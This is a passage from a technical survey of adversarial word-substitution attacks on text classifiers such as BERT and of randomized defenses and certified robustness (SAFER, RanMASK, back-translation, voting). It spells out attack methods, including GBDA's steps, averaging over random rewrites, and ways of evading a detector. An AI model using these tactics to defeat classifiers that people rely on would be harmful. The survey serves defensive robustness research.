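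Noise must be large to change which word an embedding is closest to, because embedding spaces have hundreds of dimensions. A noisy vector is closer to a neighbour than to the original word only if the noise has moved it more than halfway in that neighbour's direction. In one vocabulary with 300-dimensional embeddings, the nearest neighbour is 5.8 away on average, so the halfway point is 2.9 away. But the component of random noise in any particular direction is typically its length divided by √300, or about a seventeenth of its length. The noise must therefore be about 50 long for that component to reach 2.9.

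Noise of this size only slightly favours close neighbours over distant ones. Switching the choice from the nearest neighbour to the second-nearest takes a noise component of only 0.28, and switching it to the 101st takes 1.0. With 400,000 words in the vocabulary, the result is often a distant word. Asghar and colleagues compare the original word to Hawaii, because a random move from there usually ends in the ocean, where Hawaii is still the nearest US state. The same move from Kansas may well end in a neighbouring state.

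A defender can avoid this by passing the noisy vector straight to the network, as defenses that add noise to the embeddings or hidden layers do. The smoothing theorem then gives a certificate, but it covers distances between embeddings, not edits to the text. In the vocabulary above, a word's nearest neighbour is 5.8 away on average, so the radius of 1.16 from the ship example would not cover replacing a single word with its nearest neighbour. To cover that, the defender would need to raise σ from 0.5 to about 2.5, and the classifier might then no longer be right on 99% of the noisy copies.

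Certificates that don't use randomness have the same problem. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, describe a common method for images that computes the network's possible outputs for all inputs inside a box. For text, the box must contain the embedding of every permitted replacement. If the attacker may replace any one word with any other, the box must be that wide at every position, so it contains every sentence of the same length. No useful classifier gives all those sentences the same label, so earlier methods restricted the attacker to short lists of synonyms.

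Zhang and colleagues call a certified radius "practical" only if it corresponds to changes in the words themselves. In their comparison of earlier defenses, CISS, which uses Gaussian noise, does not meet this standard.

### Many text attacks have no gradient to obscure

Expectation over transformation repairs unreliable gradients, but TextFooler and BERT-Attack use none. A randomized defense disturbs the scores they compare instead.

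Suppose deleting one word lowers the score for the true label by 0.35 on average, and deleting another lowers it by 0.30. If randomness gives each score a standard deviation of 0.1, an attacker who queries once per word ranks the two in the wrong order 36% of the time. Averaging 25 queries per word reduces this to about 4%, but ranking the words of a twelve-word sentence then takes 325 queries instead of 13, counting those for the full sentence.

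Wang, Bao and colleagues tried this kind of averaging against a defense based on random synonyms, and it lowered accuracy by only 2 to 7 points. They explain that image attackers average to find the right direction, which doesn't exist for text attackers. In their view, averaging in text only filters out altered sentences that fail on some random draws, and few may succeed on most draws. This understates the benefit of averaging, which also corrects the ranking of words. But the attacker still has to search by trial and error, and averaging makes each trial take more computation.

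The protection is weaker against attackers who know the network's weights. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) still calls optimization over discrete tokens a central difficulty for text attacks, but attackers have ways around it. Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, introduced an attack called GBDA that works as follows:

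1. Give every position in the text a probability for each token in the vocabulary.
2. Draw random weights based on these probabilities and feed the network the weighted average of the token embeddings. A position might be 70% "happy" and 30% "glad".
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the probabilities and adjust them. The loss includes penalties for awkward language and for straying from the original meaning.
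4. Repeat the second and third steps many times. Then draw real sentences from the final probabilities until one of them fools the classifier.

The mixtures in the second step are not words, but they let the attacker move smoothly from one word to another. On a collection of news items, GBDA reduced a BERT classifier's accuracy to 2.5%, compared with 10.6% for BERT-Attack. The altered texts had an average cosine similarity of 0.82 to the originals, but given Cao's results for negation, this does not guarantee that they kept the same meaning. The technique is still in use. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) computes slopes through the same kind of mixture, without the random draws.

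GBDA already optimizes an average over random draws, so an attacker could include the defender's random edits in that average. This would be a direct text version of expectation over transformation. Wang's adaptive attacks were based only on TextFooler and BERT-Attack, so they don't show how well random edits would defend against this version of GBDA.

### Noise around different words may not overlap

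A certificate needs two distributions to overlap. Their overlap is 1 minus their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. The distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no outcomes in common.

For two Gaussian clouds whose centres are a distance d apart, the densities are equal halfway between the centres. The first cloud has a share Φ(d/2σ) on its own side of that midpoint, and the second has a share 1 − Φ(d/2σ) there. The total variation is the difference:

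TV = 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1

With σ = 0.5 and d = 0.1, this is about 0.08.

Suppose a defender replaces each word with a random choice from its list of 100 synonyms. If the attacker swaps a word for another whose list shares 60 words with the original word's list, the overlap is 60 × 1/100 = 0.6, so the total variation is 0.40. If the lists have no words in common, the total variation is 1.

| Noise | Total variation | Least share of correct votes after the attack, if 99% were correct before |
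|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, σ = 0.5, distance 0.1 | 0.08 | 98.3% |
| Synonym lists sharing 60 of 100 words | 0.40 | 59% |
| Synonym lists sharing no words | 1 | 0% |

The last column describes the worst possible classifier. When the lists share 60 words, it is right on all 40 words that appear only in the original list, where correct answers don't help after the attack. To be right 99% of the time before the attack, it must also be right on 59 of the 60 shared words. It can be wrong on the remaining shared word and all 40 new words, so 59% of its votes after the attack are correct, which is still a majority.

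This calculation also shows why text certificates have no formula as simple as the Gaussian one. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities rises smoothly, so a single threshold can match any share of correct votes exactly. With the synonym lists, the ratio takes only three values: zero for words in the first list alone, one for shared words, and infinity for words in the second list alone. To match a share of 99.5%, the worst classifier would need to be right on 59 and a half shared words. Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual solution in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*, which is to sort the possible outcomes by their ratio and fill the required share in that order, counting part of an outcome if necessary. They also show that for inputs combining text with an image, Gaussian noise on the image makes the combined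 ratio smooth again, so a single threshold is enough.

Zhang and colleagues object to drawing uniformly from synonym lists, because a close synonym should be more likely to be chosen than a distant one. Unequal probabilities may keep the noisy copies more readable, but they can also reduce the overlap between different words' replacements, because each word is then replaced more often by its own closest synonyms.

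Using the whole vocabulary as every word's list guarantees some overlap, but a certificate then requires heavy noise. Suppose the defender keeps each word with probability 1 − q and otherwise draws a random word from the vocabulary. For any two different words, the overlap is exactly q. With q = 1%, the total variation is 0.99, and no certificate is possible. Even if the base classifier is right on practically every noisy copy, a majority is certain to survive one changed word only if q is above one half, so more than half of the text would have to be random words. An image defender can use weaker noise and certify a smaller change, but a text defender cannot, because the smallest possible change is one word.

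### The attacker has a limited set of texts to choose from

Discreteness also helps the defender. In a 20-word review with 50 possible replacements per word, the attacker can change one word in 1,000 ways. The defender can run the classifier on all of them, and if none changes the prediction, no attack using just one of these replacements will work. The attacker can change exactly two words in 475,000 ways and three in 142.5 million. At 1,000 texts per second, checking all the three-word changes would take about 40 hours.

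The set of possible images within a budget is also finite when colour values are whole numbers, but it is far too large to check exhaustively. Moving each of 3,072 values by up to 8 steps in either direction gives about 10 to the power 3,780 images. Choosing the original or any of 50 replacements for each of 20 words gives about 10 to the power 34 texts, which is far fewer but still too many to check.

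Checking every possible change soon takes a lot of computation if the attacker can edit characters. Abad Rocamora and colleagues note that an existing method may need tens of thousands of runs to cover every single-character replacement in a long text. They limit how much a network's scores can change per unit of edit distance, which gives a certificate in one run and also covers insertions and deletions. They certified 38.8% of news items against one character edit and 13.9% against two. Their method works for convolutional networks, an older and simpler design than BERT.

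The attacker has to search the same set, which is hard in theory. *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2018) proves that finding the best attack is NP-hard even for convex classifiers, so no fast method is likely to solve every case. But an attacker only needs an attack that works, not the best one. The paper also proves that, for two kinds of text classifier, the attacker's objective has diminishing returns, which lets simple greedy searches do well.

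*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) proposes measuring the strength of text attacks by the computation they use instead of by distance from the original input. For images, allowing a larger perturbation makes the attack stronger without adding computation per step. For text, allowing more token changes adds more combinations than the attacker can try, so a search with a fixed number of queries may not improve. On this view, a defense that multiplies the number of queries an attack needs is more useful for text than for images, as long as attackers don't find a better search method.

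## Randomly rewriting the text before it is classified

The nearest text equivalent of randomly resizing an image is to change some of the words at random and classify the result. These defenses rely on the observation that classifiers tolerate random synonyms much better than carefully chosen ones. Wang and Wang (2020), in *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding*, tested this on long film reviews with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a text word by word. The LSTM classified 88.8% of unaltered reviews correctly. Its accuracy fell to 80.6% when an attacker kept swapping in random synonyms until the answer changed, and to 26.3% under PWWS, an attack that picks the words and synonyms with the most effect on the classifier's scores. Replacing some words at random may therefore undo an attack that depends on a particular combination of words.

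### Random synonyms in training and prediction

Wang and Wang's defense, random substitution encoding, rewrites each text in three steps:

1. Draw the share of words to replace from a fixed range.
2. Pick that share of the words at random.
3. Replace each of them with a random synonym.

During training, the program rewrites every text afresh on each pass through the collection, so the network sees many versions of a review with the same label. At prediction time, it rewrites the input once and classifies the result. The attacker can query the complete system, including the random step. These are the accuracies on film reviews:

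| Network | Clean, no defense | Clean, random synonyms | PWWS, no defense | PWWS, fixed synonyms | PWWS, random synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 88.8% | 87.0% | 26.3% | 77.3% | 82.2% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 89.5% | 86.5% | 27.3% | 76.1% | 79.3% |
| Convolutional network | 87.6% | 87.8% | 13.5% | 71.1% | 81.2% |

The column for fixed synonyms gives results for an earlier defense that uses no randomness and assigns the same embedding to all words in a group of synonyms. That defense achieves most of the same improvement, so much of the benefit seems to come from making the network less sensitive to synonym changes. Wang and Wang copied those figures from the earlier paper because its code was not available, so the remaining gap of 3 to 10 points is uncertain. They also did not test a network trained on random synonyms but given unchanged text at prediction time, which would have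 shown how much randomizing the text at that stage adds.

### Voting over rewritten copies

A single random rewriting can spoil a clean text, so other defenders classify several copies and combine the answers. Swenor and Kalita (2022), in *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on Sentiment Analysis Models*, call their version the Random Perturbations Defense:

1. Split the review into sentences and make seven copies of each sentence.
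2. In every copy, pick a random word five times. Each time, correct its spelling, replace it with a random synonym or delete it.
3. Classify each copy separately as positive or negative, and return the majority answer.

So a review of ten sentences gets 70 votes. A variant that takes less compute draws 41 sentences from the review, with repeats, and makes one edit in each.

Swenor and Kalita tested both versions on film reviews already altered by one of seven attacks, using 100 reviews for most attacks. TextFooler had reduced accuracy to 1%, and the defense raised it to 83.2%. Against PWWS, accuracy rose from 0% to 81.8%. The weakest result was 60.0%, against a synonym attack by Volodymyr Kuleshov and colleagues. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 80%, so the defense seemed to restore nearly all the lost accuracy.

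The variant that needs less compute raised accuracy against TextFooler from 1% to 80.2%, but the random edits can hardly explain this gain. This variant makes one edit per sentence, and a spelling check leaves a correctly spelled synonym unchanged. If the three kinds of edit are equally likely, a synonym that TextFooler has put into a 20-word sentence remains in about 97% of the copies of that sentence. Even with five edits, it remains in about 84%.

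A more likely explanation is that the attacks were made against a different classifier from the one used in the defense. Swenor and Kalita created the altered reviews by attacking one BERT model, then used a different, ready-made sentiment classifier for the votes. *Using Random Perturbations to Mitigate Adversarial Attacks on NLP Models* (Swenor, 2022), a short summary of the work, confirms that the 80% clean accuracy belongs to this second classifier. Altered texts often fail to fool a model they weren't designed for, and this model was also given the reviews one sentence at a time. The published comparison doesn't include its accuracy on the attacked reviews without random edits, which would have shown how much the edits add.

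The tuning results are also puzzling. Against an attack called BAE, accuracy fell from 79% with seven copies per sentence to 50% with ten, although each copy had five edits in both cases. Extra copies of the same kind should make a vote steadier. Swenor and Kalita offer a mathematical argument that their defense overcomes small attacks, but the quantity they treat as its probability of success is a count of possible word choices. For ten sentences of 20 words, it comes to more than a million, and a probability cannot exceed 1.

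Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, use a similar vote to detect attacks:

1. Make 25 copies of the text. In each, replace 60% of the words with random synonyms, or 80% for long film reviews, and leave the most common words alone.
2. Classify all the copies and add up their scores for each label.
3. Classify the original text too. If its label differs from the one with the highest total, flag the text as adversarial and return the label from the vote.

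When the two labels agree, returning either one gives the same answer. The final answer is therefore always the result of the vote, and the detector only adds a warning.

Wang, Xiong and He chose this design after a small experiment on news items that TextFooler had altered. Hiding 40% of the words at random restored the correct label for about half of these items, while accuracy on unaltered items stayed above 90%. Replacing words with random synonyms worked better than hiding them, although many of the replacements were poor. In one copy of an item about web browsers, the phrase "puts users at risk", which described a security flaw, became "blue users at risk". The classifier still recognized the topic as technology because most of the other words were consistent with it.

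These are their results for BERT against finished TextFooler attacks. The comparison method, FGWS, has no randomness and replaces every rare word with its most frequent synonym:

| Texts | Clean, no defense | Clean, random vote | TextFooler, no defense | TextFooler, FGWS | TextFooler, random vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News items | 94.9% | 94.6% | 61.3% | 89.2% | 92.5% |
| Film reviews | 91.9% | 92.1% | 9.5% | 83.0% | 89.1% |
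| Questions and answers | 76.7% | 75.8% | 17.9% | 66.0% | 71.6% |

Wang, Xiong and He ran a harder test on news items with a convolutional network, letting the attacker query the detector as well as the classifier. TextFooler reduced FGWS from 77.5% to 50.7%, presumably because an attacker can evade it by using only frequent words. The random vote fell only from 86.0% to 85.0%. The researchers suggest that the vote's uncertainty makes it hard for the attacker to find good replacements.

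The vote may be the more important reason. When the defender replaces 60% of the words in every copy, the attacker's word survives in only 40% of them. That word and the original are synonyms, so their random replacements often overlap, and the copies look much the same before and after the attack. The defender does not need to keep the random draws secret for this to work. Accuracy was stable with ten or more copies. In image experiments by Lucas and colleagues, votes over five or more copies were about equally robust whether the noise was fresh or frozen. Testing a version that makes the same synonym choices on every query would show whether this also holds for text.

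Later work supports the idea that finished attacks are fragile. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) brings the voting method back to images, adding noise to every pixel instead of swapping in synonyms, and also uses 25 votes. This sometimes restored the right labels, but only if the noise level suited the images and the attack. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) drops the randomness. It uses a network trained to spot replaced words, hides the most suspicious ones, and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes sharply. This takes two queries to the classifier instead of 26. However, the paper's attacker can query only the classifier, not the detector, so the method has not yet been tested against an attack designed to defeat it.

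### Rewriting finished attacks and rewriting every query

The broadest study of random rewriting is the 2022 paper by Wang, Bao and colleagues. They protected a BERT classifier for short film reviews in four ways:

- **Synonyms.** The defender replaces a random 25% of the words with random synonyms.
- **Adverbs.** The defender inserts random neutral adverbs before verbs, so that a film "exquisitely newly blends" music and dance.
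- **Masked-word prediction.** The defender hides a random part of the sentence and lets a language model fill it in. In one example, a musical from India became a musical from China.
- **Back-translation.** The defender translates the sentence into another language and back.

A spelling checker corrects each text first, which probably explains part of the protection against attacks that misspell words.

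They tested each method in two positions. In one test, the attacker works against the bare classifier, and the defender rewrites only the finished adversarial text. In the other, the defender rewrites every text the attacker submits during the search, so all the scores the attacker sees come from rewritten versions. These are the accuracies without any retraining on rewritten texts:

| Rewriting | Clean | TextFooler, finished text | TextFooler, every query | BERT-Attack, finished text | BERT-Attack, every query |
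|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Synonyms | 90.5% | 59.6% | 74.5% | 35.2% | 68.5% |
| Adverbs | 89.5% | 54.9% | 71.0% | 43.7% | 61.0% |
| Masked-word prediction | 86.2% | 57.2% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 59.5% |
| Back-translation | 91.5% | 76.6% | 36.0% | 54.1% | 8.5% |

For the three random edits, accuracy is higher when the attacker can query the defended system. Wang, Bao and colleagues explain that in this case rewriting not only undoes some of the attacker's changes but also distorts the scores that TextFooler and BERT-Attack use to rank words and choose replacements.

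But an attacker who knows about the defense and has a copy of the classifier can run BERT-Attack on that copy, where the scores are exact, and submit only the finished text. With random synonyms as the defense, this leaves an accuracy of 35.2%, compared with 68.5% when the attack searches through the defense. The lower figure is the better estimate of robustness, because a defense should be judged against the best available attack. Adverbs and masked-word prediction do better than synonyms when BERT-Attack is run this way, with accuracies of 43.7% and 43.1%. The higher figures, such as 68.5%, apply only to attackers who have no copy of the classifier and can't build a good substitute.

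As with randomized image classifiers, the attacker can also resubmit a finished text until one of its random rewritings is misclassified.

The same pattern appears in *Don't sweat the small stuff, classify the rest*, where Rusert and Srinivasan (2022) take a vote over random samples of the text. Attackers who did not know about the defense succeeded 13 to 36% of the time, while attackers who knew about it succeeded only 1 to 10% of the time. Rusert and Srinivasan attribute this partly to the unreliable feedback. But extra knowledge can't make the best possible attack weaker, so the informed attackers were using their knowledge badly.

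The effect of retraining on rewritten texts depended on the type of edit. With adverbs, retraining raised clean accuracy from 89.5% to 91.5% but lowered accuracy from 61.0% to 38.5% when BERT-Attack queried the defended system. Gao and colleagues found a similar trade-off for images, where a network that learns to ignore the random transformation also loses its protection. With synonyms, accuracy under attack rose slightly, from 68.5% to 69.6%. A network that has learned to ignore random synonyms may also be less sensitive to the attacker's synonyms, whereas learning to ignore adverbs helps little against a synonym attack.

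### Why back-translation fails

Back-translation was the best defense against adversarial texts that TextFooler and BERT-Attack had already produced, but it did not help when the attacker could query the classifier through it. Under BERT-Attack, accuracy was then 8.5%, below the undefended classifier's 11.8%. Wang, Bao and colleagues point out that the translator is also a neural network, so the attacker can exploit its weaknesses along with the classifier's. A translation program also usually gives the same output for the same text, so the attacker's scores contain no random noise and an ordinary search can look for replacements that survive translation.

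Bhandari and Chen (2023), in *Lost In Translation*, built such an attack. They first found that translating an altered film review into Spanish, German or French and back undid, on average, more than 66% of successful attacks in at least one of the three languages. They then added this round-trip translation to the search, keeping a replacement only if the text still fooled the classifier afterward. With a limit of 40 candidates per word, the new version of TextFooler succeeded 70.7% as often as the original on film reviews and 60.0% as often on business reviews. All of its successes survive translation through the languages the attacker chose, as long as the defender uses the same translator.

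Choosing the language at random would help only a little. When Bhandari and Chen designed the attack for two of the languages and tested it on the third, it worked in 67 to 74% of cases, compared with about 51% for ordinary TextFooler. But the attack has to change more of the text. On business reviews, it altered 56% of the words instead of 41%, so it is doubtful that all these texts kept their meaning.

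A better rewriter still needs such a test. *Reformulation is All You Need* (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to paraphrase, summarize or back-translate attacked texts, and reported that accuracy recovered to more than 75%. But those attacks were finished before the rewriting began, and back-translation had already looked strong in that setting.

### Averaging over five rewritings

For their final system, Wang, Bao and colleagues combined random synonyms with a second BERT model, trained to detect adversarial texts. The system rewrites only the texts that this detector flags. They also trained the classifier on rewritten texts. Clean accuracy on short film reviews was 92.4%, almost the same as without a defense.

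They then adapted expectation over transformation, the averaging attack on randomized image classifiers. For every candidate text, the attacker creates five random rewritings, submits them and uses the average score. The rest of TextFooler and BERT-Attack stays the same. The starting figures match those of the combined system, so the test seems to include the detector:

| Texts | TextFooler | TextFooler with averaging | BERT-Attack | BERT-Attack with averaging |
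|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST2) | 72.3% | 65.8% | 65.1% | 59.3% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 66.2% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 53.1% |
| Long film reviews | 89.2% | 87.3% | 85.4% | 82.6% |
| Sentence pairs | 68.1% | 63.4% | 66.5% | 60.2% |

Wang, Bao and colleagues give three reasons for the small effect. The first two, discussed earlier, are that most text attackers have no gradient to follow and that averaging in text can only rule out sentences that fail after rewriting. The third is that there are only finitely many meaningful sentences, so the attacker may not find one that passes within a limited number of queries.

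These reasons explain why text attacks are harder to repair, but the experiment doesn't show that random rewriting withstands a determined attacker. Five samples remove little of the noise. In the earlier example of two words whose effects on the score differ by 0.05, averaging five queries per word still puts them in the wrong order 21% of the time, compared with 36% for single queries. An attacker with a copy of the classifier can generate hundreds of rewritings without sending any queries. The attacker can also make the same random replacements in the rest of the sentence when comparing two candidates, which cancels much of the noise.

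The search was also poorly suited to attacking a randomized classifier. TextFooler changes each word at most once and stops as soon as the label flips, which tends to leave the text close to the decision boundary, where random rewriting can easily restore the original label. The image attacks that looked weakest against random resizing also stopped early. A stronger attacker would continue until the classifier was wrong on, say, 90% of rewritings, and would go back to earlier words when stuck. The finite search space doesn't rule this out, since even a short review has an enormous number of possible versions. An attacker who knows the classifier's weights could also use a gradient-based attack such as GBDA.

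The 2022 paper even contains the ingredients of a better attack. Because the system rewrites only flagged texts, a text that gets past the detector reaches the classifier unchanged, and there is no randomness left to average out. In a separate experiment, Wang, Bao and colleagues required attacks on an ordinary BERT classifier to avoid detection. TextFooler still succeeded on 35.9% of the SST2 reviews that BERT had classified correctly. Since BERT's clean accuracy was 92.6%, that leaves an accuracy of about 59%. The same calculation gives these figures for all four collections:

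| Texts | TextFooler on the combined system | With averaging | TextFooler avoiding the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST2) | 72.3% | 65.8% | about 59% |
| Short film reviews (MR) | 66.2% | 60.1% | about 52% |
| Long film reviews | 89.2% | 87.3% | about 54% |
| Sentence pairs | 68.1% | 63.4% | about 46% |

The last column is an estimate because the classifier in the combined system had extra training on rewritten texts. Still, avoiding the detector looks much more effective than averaging, especially on long reviews. BERT-Attack was far worse at avoiding the detector, succeeding on only 11.7% of SST2 reviews under the same restriction.

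### When confused scores look like robustness

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) show in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* how much bad feedback alone can weaken a standard text attack. A classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts these into final scores between 0 and 1. Dividing the raw scores by a small number, called the temperature, before the conversion makes the classifier extremely confident without changing its answers. Suppose there are two labels, and a word change reduces the true label's raw-score lead from 4 to 3. Normally, its final score falls from 98.2% to 95.3%. At a temperature of 0.1, it stays at 100% to at least ten decimal places, so the attacker can't tell that the change helped.

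On short film reviews, this trick raised accuracy under TextFooler from 17.8% to 54.4% and under PWWS from 20.4% to 59.3%. Clean accuracy stayed at 88.96% because no predicted label changed. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when the attacker rescaled the scores. Random rewriting is harder for an attacker to reverse, and it does undo some attacks, but a gain of 30 or 40 points under unmodified TextFooler can evidently come from distorted scores alone.

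Later tests gave much lower figures for random synonyms, even without averaging. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, ran attacks with no limit on the number of queries against several defenses. One was ADFAR, the forerunner of the 2022 system, which Bao, Wang and Zhao (2021) had described in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitutions Without Performance Sacrifice*. It also has a detector, and it replaces rare words and some random ones with frequent synonyms. Another was SAFER, which takes a vote over random synonyms and can provide certificates. These are the shares of TextFooler attacks that failed:

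| Defense | Short film reviews (SST-2) | News items | Random? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 18.2% | – |
| SAFER | 8.7% | 15.7% | Yes |
| Vote over random samples (Rusert and Srinivasan) | 6.6% | 52.6% | Yes |
| ADFAR | 19.5% | 58.3% | Yes |
| Trained rewriter (Gupta) | 24.0% | 73.0% | No |

Wang, Bao and colleagues had measured an accuracy of 75.1% for SAFER against TextFooler on SST2. The two studies are not directly comparable, since the undefended BERT classifier scored 36.2% in one and 4.8% in the other. *Searching for an Effective Defender*, a 2021 benchmark, had warned that comparisons between defenses mean little unless the attacks obey the same constraints. In Gupta's test, randomness also did little to increase the number of queries the attacker made. On the film reviews, TextFooler used 92 queries per text against SAFER, 95 against the undefended classifier and 115 against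 ADFAR.

The random methods did better on news items, which are longer and contain many words that indicate the topic. The label of a short review depends on a few words, so random edits are more likely to obscure it. Rusert and Srinivasan's vote had a clean accuracy of 90.8% on news items but only 76.8% on the reviews.

Gupta's own defense rewrites texts without randomness. The group trained a language model to turn TextFooler's altered texts, including intermediate versions from its search, back into the originals. Clean accuracy on SST-2 was 92.0%. The average share of failed attempts over five attacks rose from 21.9% with a rewriter of 60 million parameters to 45.9% with one of 3 billion. The improvement depends on the attack. Against BAE, which chooses its replacements with BERT as BERT-Attack does, the standard rewriter raised the share of failed attempts on SST-2 only from 33.9% to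 34.2%.

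## Guarantees against word substitution from random synonyms and masks

A classifier that votes over randomly rewritten copies of a text can be proven robust, as can one that votes over noisy copies of an image, if the copies of an attacked text largely coincide with the copies of the original. Ordinary noise on words doesn't ensure this overlap, so the defender has to choose a randomization that does. One method replaces each word with a random draw from a list that the word shares with its synonyms. Another masks so many words that the attacker's changes are usually hidden.

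### Overlapping lists of synonyms

SAFER, a vote over random synonym substitutions, stopped few TextFooler attacks in tests by Gupta and colleagues. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020) had designed it for a more restricted attacker, who may replace every word in a text but only with synonyms from a known table. For each word, the table contains the word itself and all words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its own. Ye and colleagues first adjusted the embeddings to bring synonyms together and move opposites apart.

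The defender draws from a larger list. Starting with x, the defender collects its synonyms, then their synonyms, and so on until no new words turn up, and keeps the 100 words most similar to x, or all of them if there are 100 or fewer. To make a random copy of a text, the defender independently replaces each word with one chosen uniformly at random from its list.

The overlap q of a word is the smallest share of its list that also appears on the list of one of its synonyms. Suppose "good" has two synonyms in the table, and its list shares 97 of 100 words with the list of the first and 92 with the list of the second. Then q is 0.92. The proof uses these overlaps as follows:

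1. A random copy of the original text could also be a copy of the attacked text if, at every changed position, the drawn word is on both lists. The draws are independent, so the share of such copies is the product of the overlaps. It is at least Q = q₁·q₂·…·q_R, where R is the number of words the attacker can change.
2. The lists of a word and its synonyms are equally long, so each shared copy is equally likely for both texts and contributes the same votes.
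3. Only the other copies, a share of at most 1 − Q, can contribute different votes. No substitution attack can therefore move any label's share of the vote by more than 1 − Q.

The leading label's vote share can fall by at most 1 − Q and the runner-up's can rise by at most 1 − Q, so the prediction is safe if the leader's margin exceeds 2(1 − Q). As with Gaussian noise, the argument relies only on the base classifier's vote shares, not on any other property of it. Ye and colleagues also prove that vote shares alone can't give a better bound, because for some classifier with the same shares, the margin would shrink by the full amount.

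Suppose a text has ten words with synonyms, and the vote is 95% to 5%, a margin of 0.9:

| Overlap of each word | Product for ten words | Margin needed | Certified with a margin of 0.9? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.904 | 0.19 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.599 | 0.80 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 0.349 | 1.30 | No |

A margin can't exceed 1, so with an overlap of 0.9 even a unanimous vote would not be enough. The overlaps must be very high because they multiply. If a long film review had 100 attackable words, even an overlap of 0.99 for each would be too low.

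SAFER can still certify long reviews because many overlaps may be exactly 1. When a group of connected synonyms has at most 100 words, they all have the same list. Swapping one for another then leaves the distribution of random copies unchanged, so the certificate needs no extra margin for that word. For such words, SAFER resembles the earlier defense that gives all words in a synonym group the same embedding, because in both cases the classifier cannot distinguish which member of the group the text contained. The disadvantage is that a chain of synonyms can end far from the original meaning.

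### How much SAFER certifies

Ye and colleagues estimated the vote shares from 5,000 random copies of each text, at a confidence level of 99%. With two labels, the allowance for sampling error adds about 0.05 to the margin needed. On long IMDB film reviews, SAFER with BERT had a certified accuracy of 87.35%, even though the attacker could replace all the words at once. Plain BERT was 91% accurate on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under TextFooler.

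The comparison shows how much the vote can help, but the two figures may not refer to the same attacker. TextFooler normally accepts less similar replacements, so it can use words outside SAFER's table. This may be one reason SAFER did so much worse in Gupta's tests. Those tests also used short reviews and news items instead of long reviews.

The improvement over earlier certificates was smaller. With convolutional networks, the best method based on boxes around the synonyms' embeddings certified 79.74% of the IMDB reviews, and SAFER certified 81.16%. On Amazon product reviews with five possible labels, the box method certified 14.00% and SAFER 24.92%. The box method could not handle BERT, but SAFER works with any network because it needs only the base classifier's predictions.

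The size of the defender's lists involves a compromise. These are the results for the convolutional network on IMDB:

| Maximum list size | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 points |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 points |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 points |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 points |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 points |

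Longer lists overlap more, so the network certifies nearly every review it classifies correctly. But they also contain more distant words, and with 1,000 words per list, the copies lose much of the information needed to classify them.

### Hiding pixels

Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, object that a defender can't know which synonyms an attacker will use. BERT-Attack generates its replacements during the attack, and other attackers misspell words. Their defense, RanMASK, is adapted from a method for images. Its guarantee allows any replacement words but limits how many words the attacker may change.

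Random ablation, which Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, protects against an attacker who changes only a few pixels but can give them any colour. The defender classifies the image thousands of times, each time keeping a small random selection of pixels and hiding the rest, and takes a vote. The attack can change a vote only when the selection includes a changed pixel, because otherwise the classifier receives the same input from the original and the attacked image.

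The median certificate is the largest number of changed pixels against which the defense can certify at least half of the test images, counting misclassified images as failures. Levine and Feizi reported these results:

| Images | Pixels kept | Clean accuracy | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 45 of 784 | 96.7% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 75 of 1,024 | 78.3% | 7 pixels |
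| ImageNet | 1,000 of 50,176 | 61.0% | 16 pixels |

Marking which pixels are missing helps the classifier. Guang-He Lee and colleagues developed a similar defense at the same time, but replaced pixels with random colours instead of blanks. Their median certificates were 4 pixels on MNIST and one colour value of one pixel on ImageNet. With random colours, the classifier has to infer which pixels are real. Levine and Feizi calculated that, for the same certificate, their pixel selections carry more than twice as much information about an ImageNet-sized image as Lee's randomly coloured versions do, assuming that all images are equally likely. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) later derived a nearly optimal bound for random ablation that also covers classifiers that return several labels.

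### Hiding words

RanMASK does the same with words. The defender replaces a random selection of words with blanks, labels the result with the base classifier, and repeats this many times. Masks suit BERT and similar models because these models were pretrained to fill in blanks. The developers then fine-tune the classifier on masked texts.

Suppose a text has n words, the defender keeps k of them, and the attacker has changed d. The first changed word is hidden with probability (n − k)/n. If it is, n − 1 positions remain, of which n − k − 1 are hidden, so the second is hidden with probability (n − k − 1)/(n − 1), and so on. The probability H that the mask hides every changed word is the product of d such fractions:

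H = (n − k)/n · (n − k − 1)/(n − 1) · … · (n − k − d + 1)/(n − d + 1)

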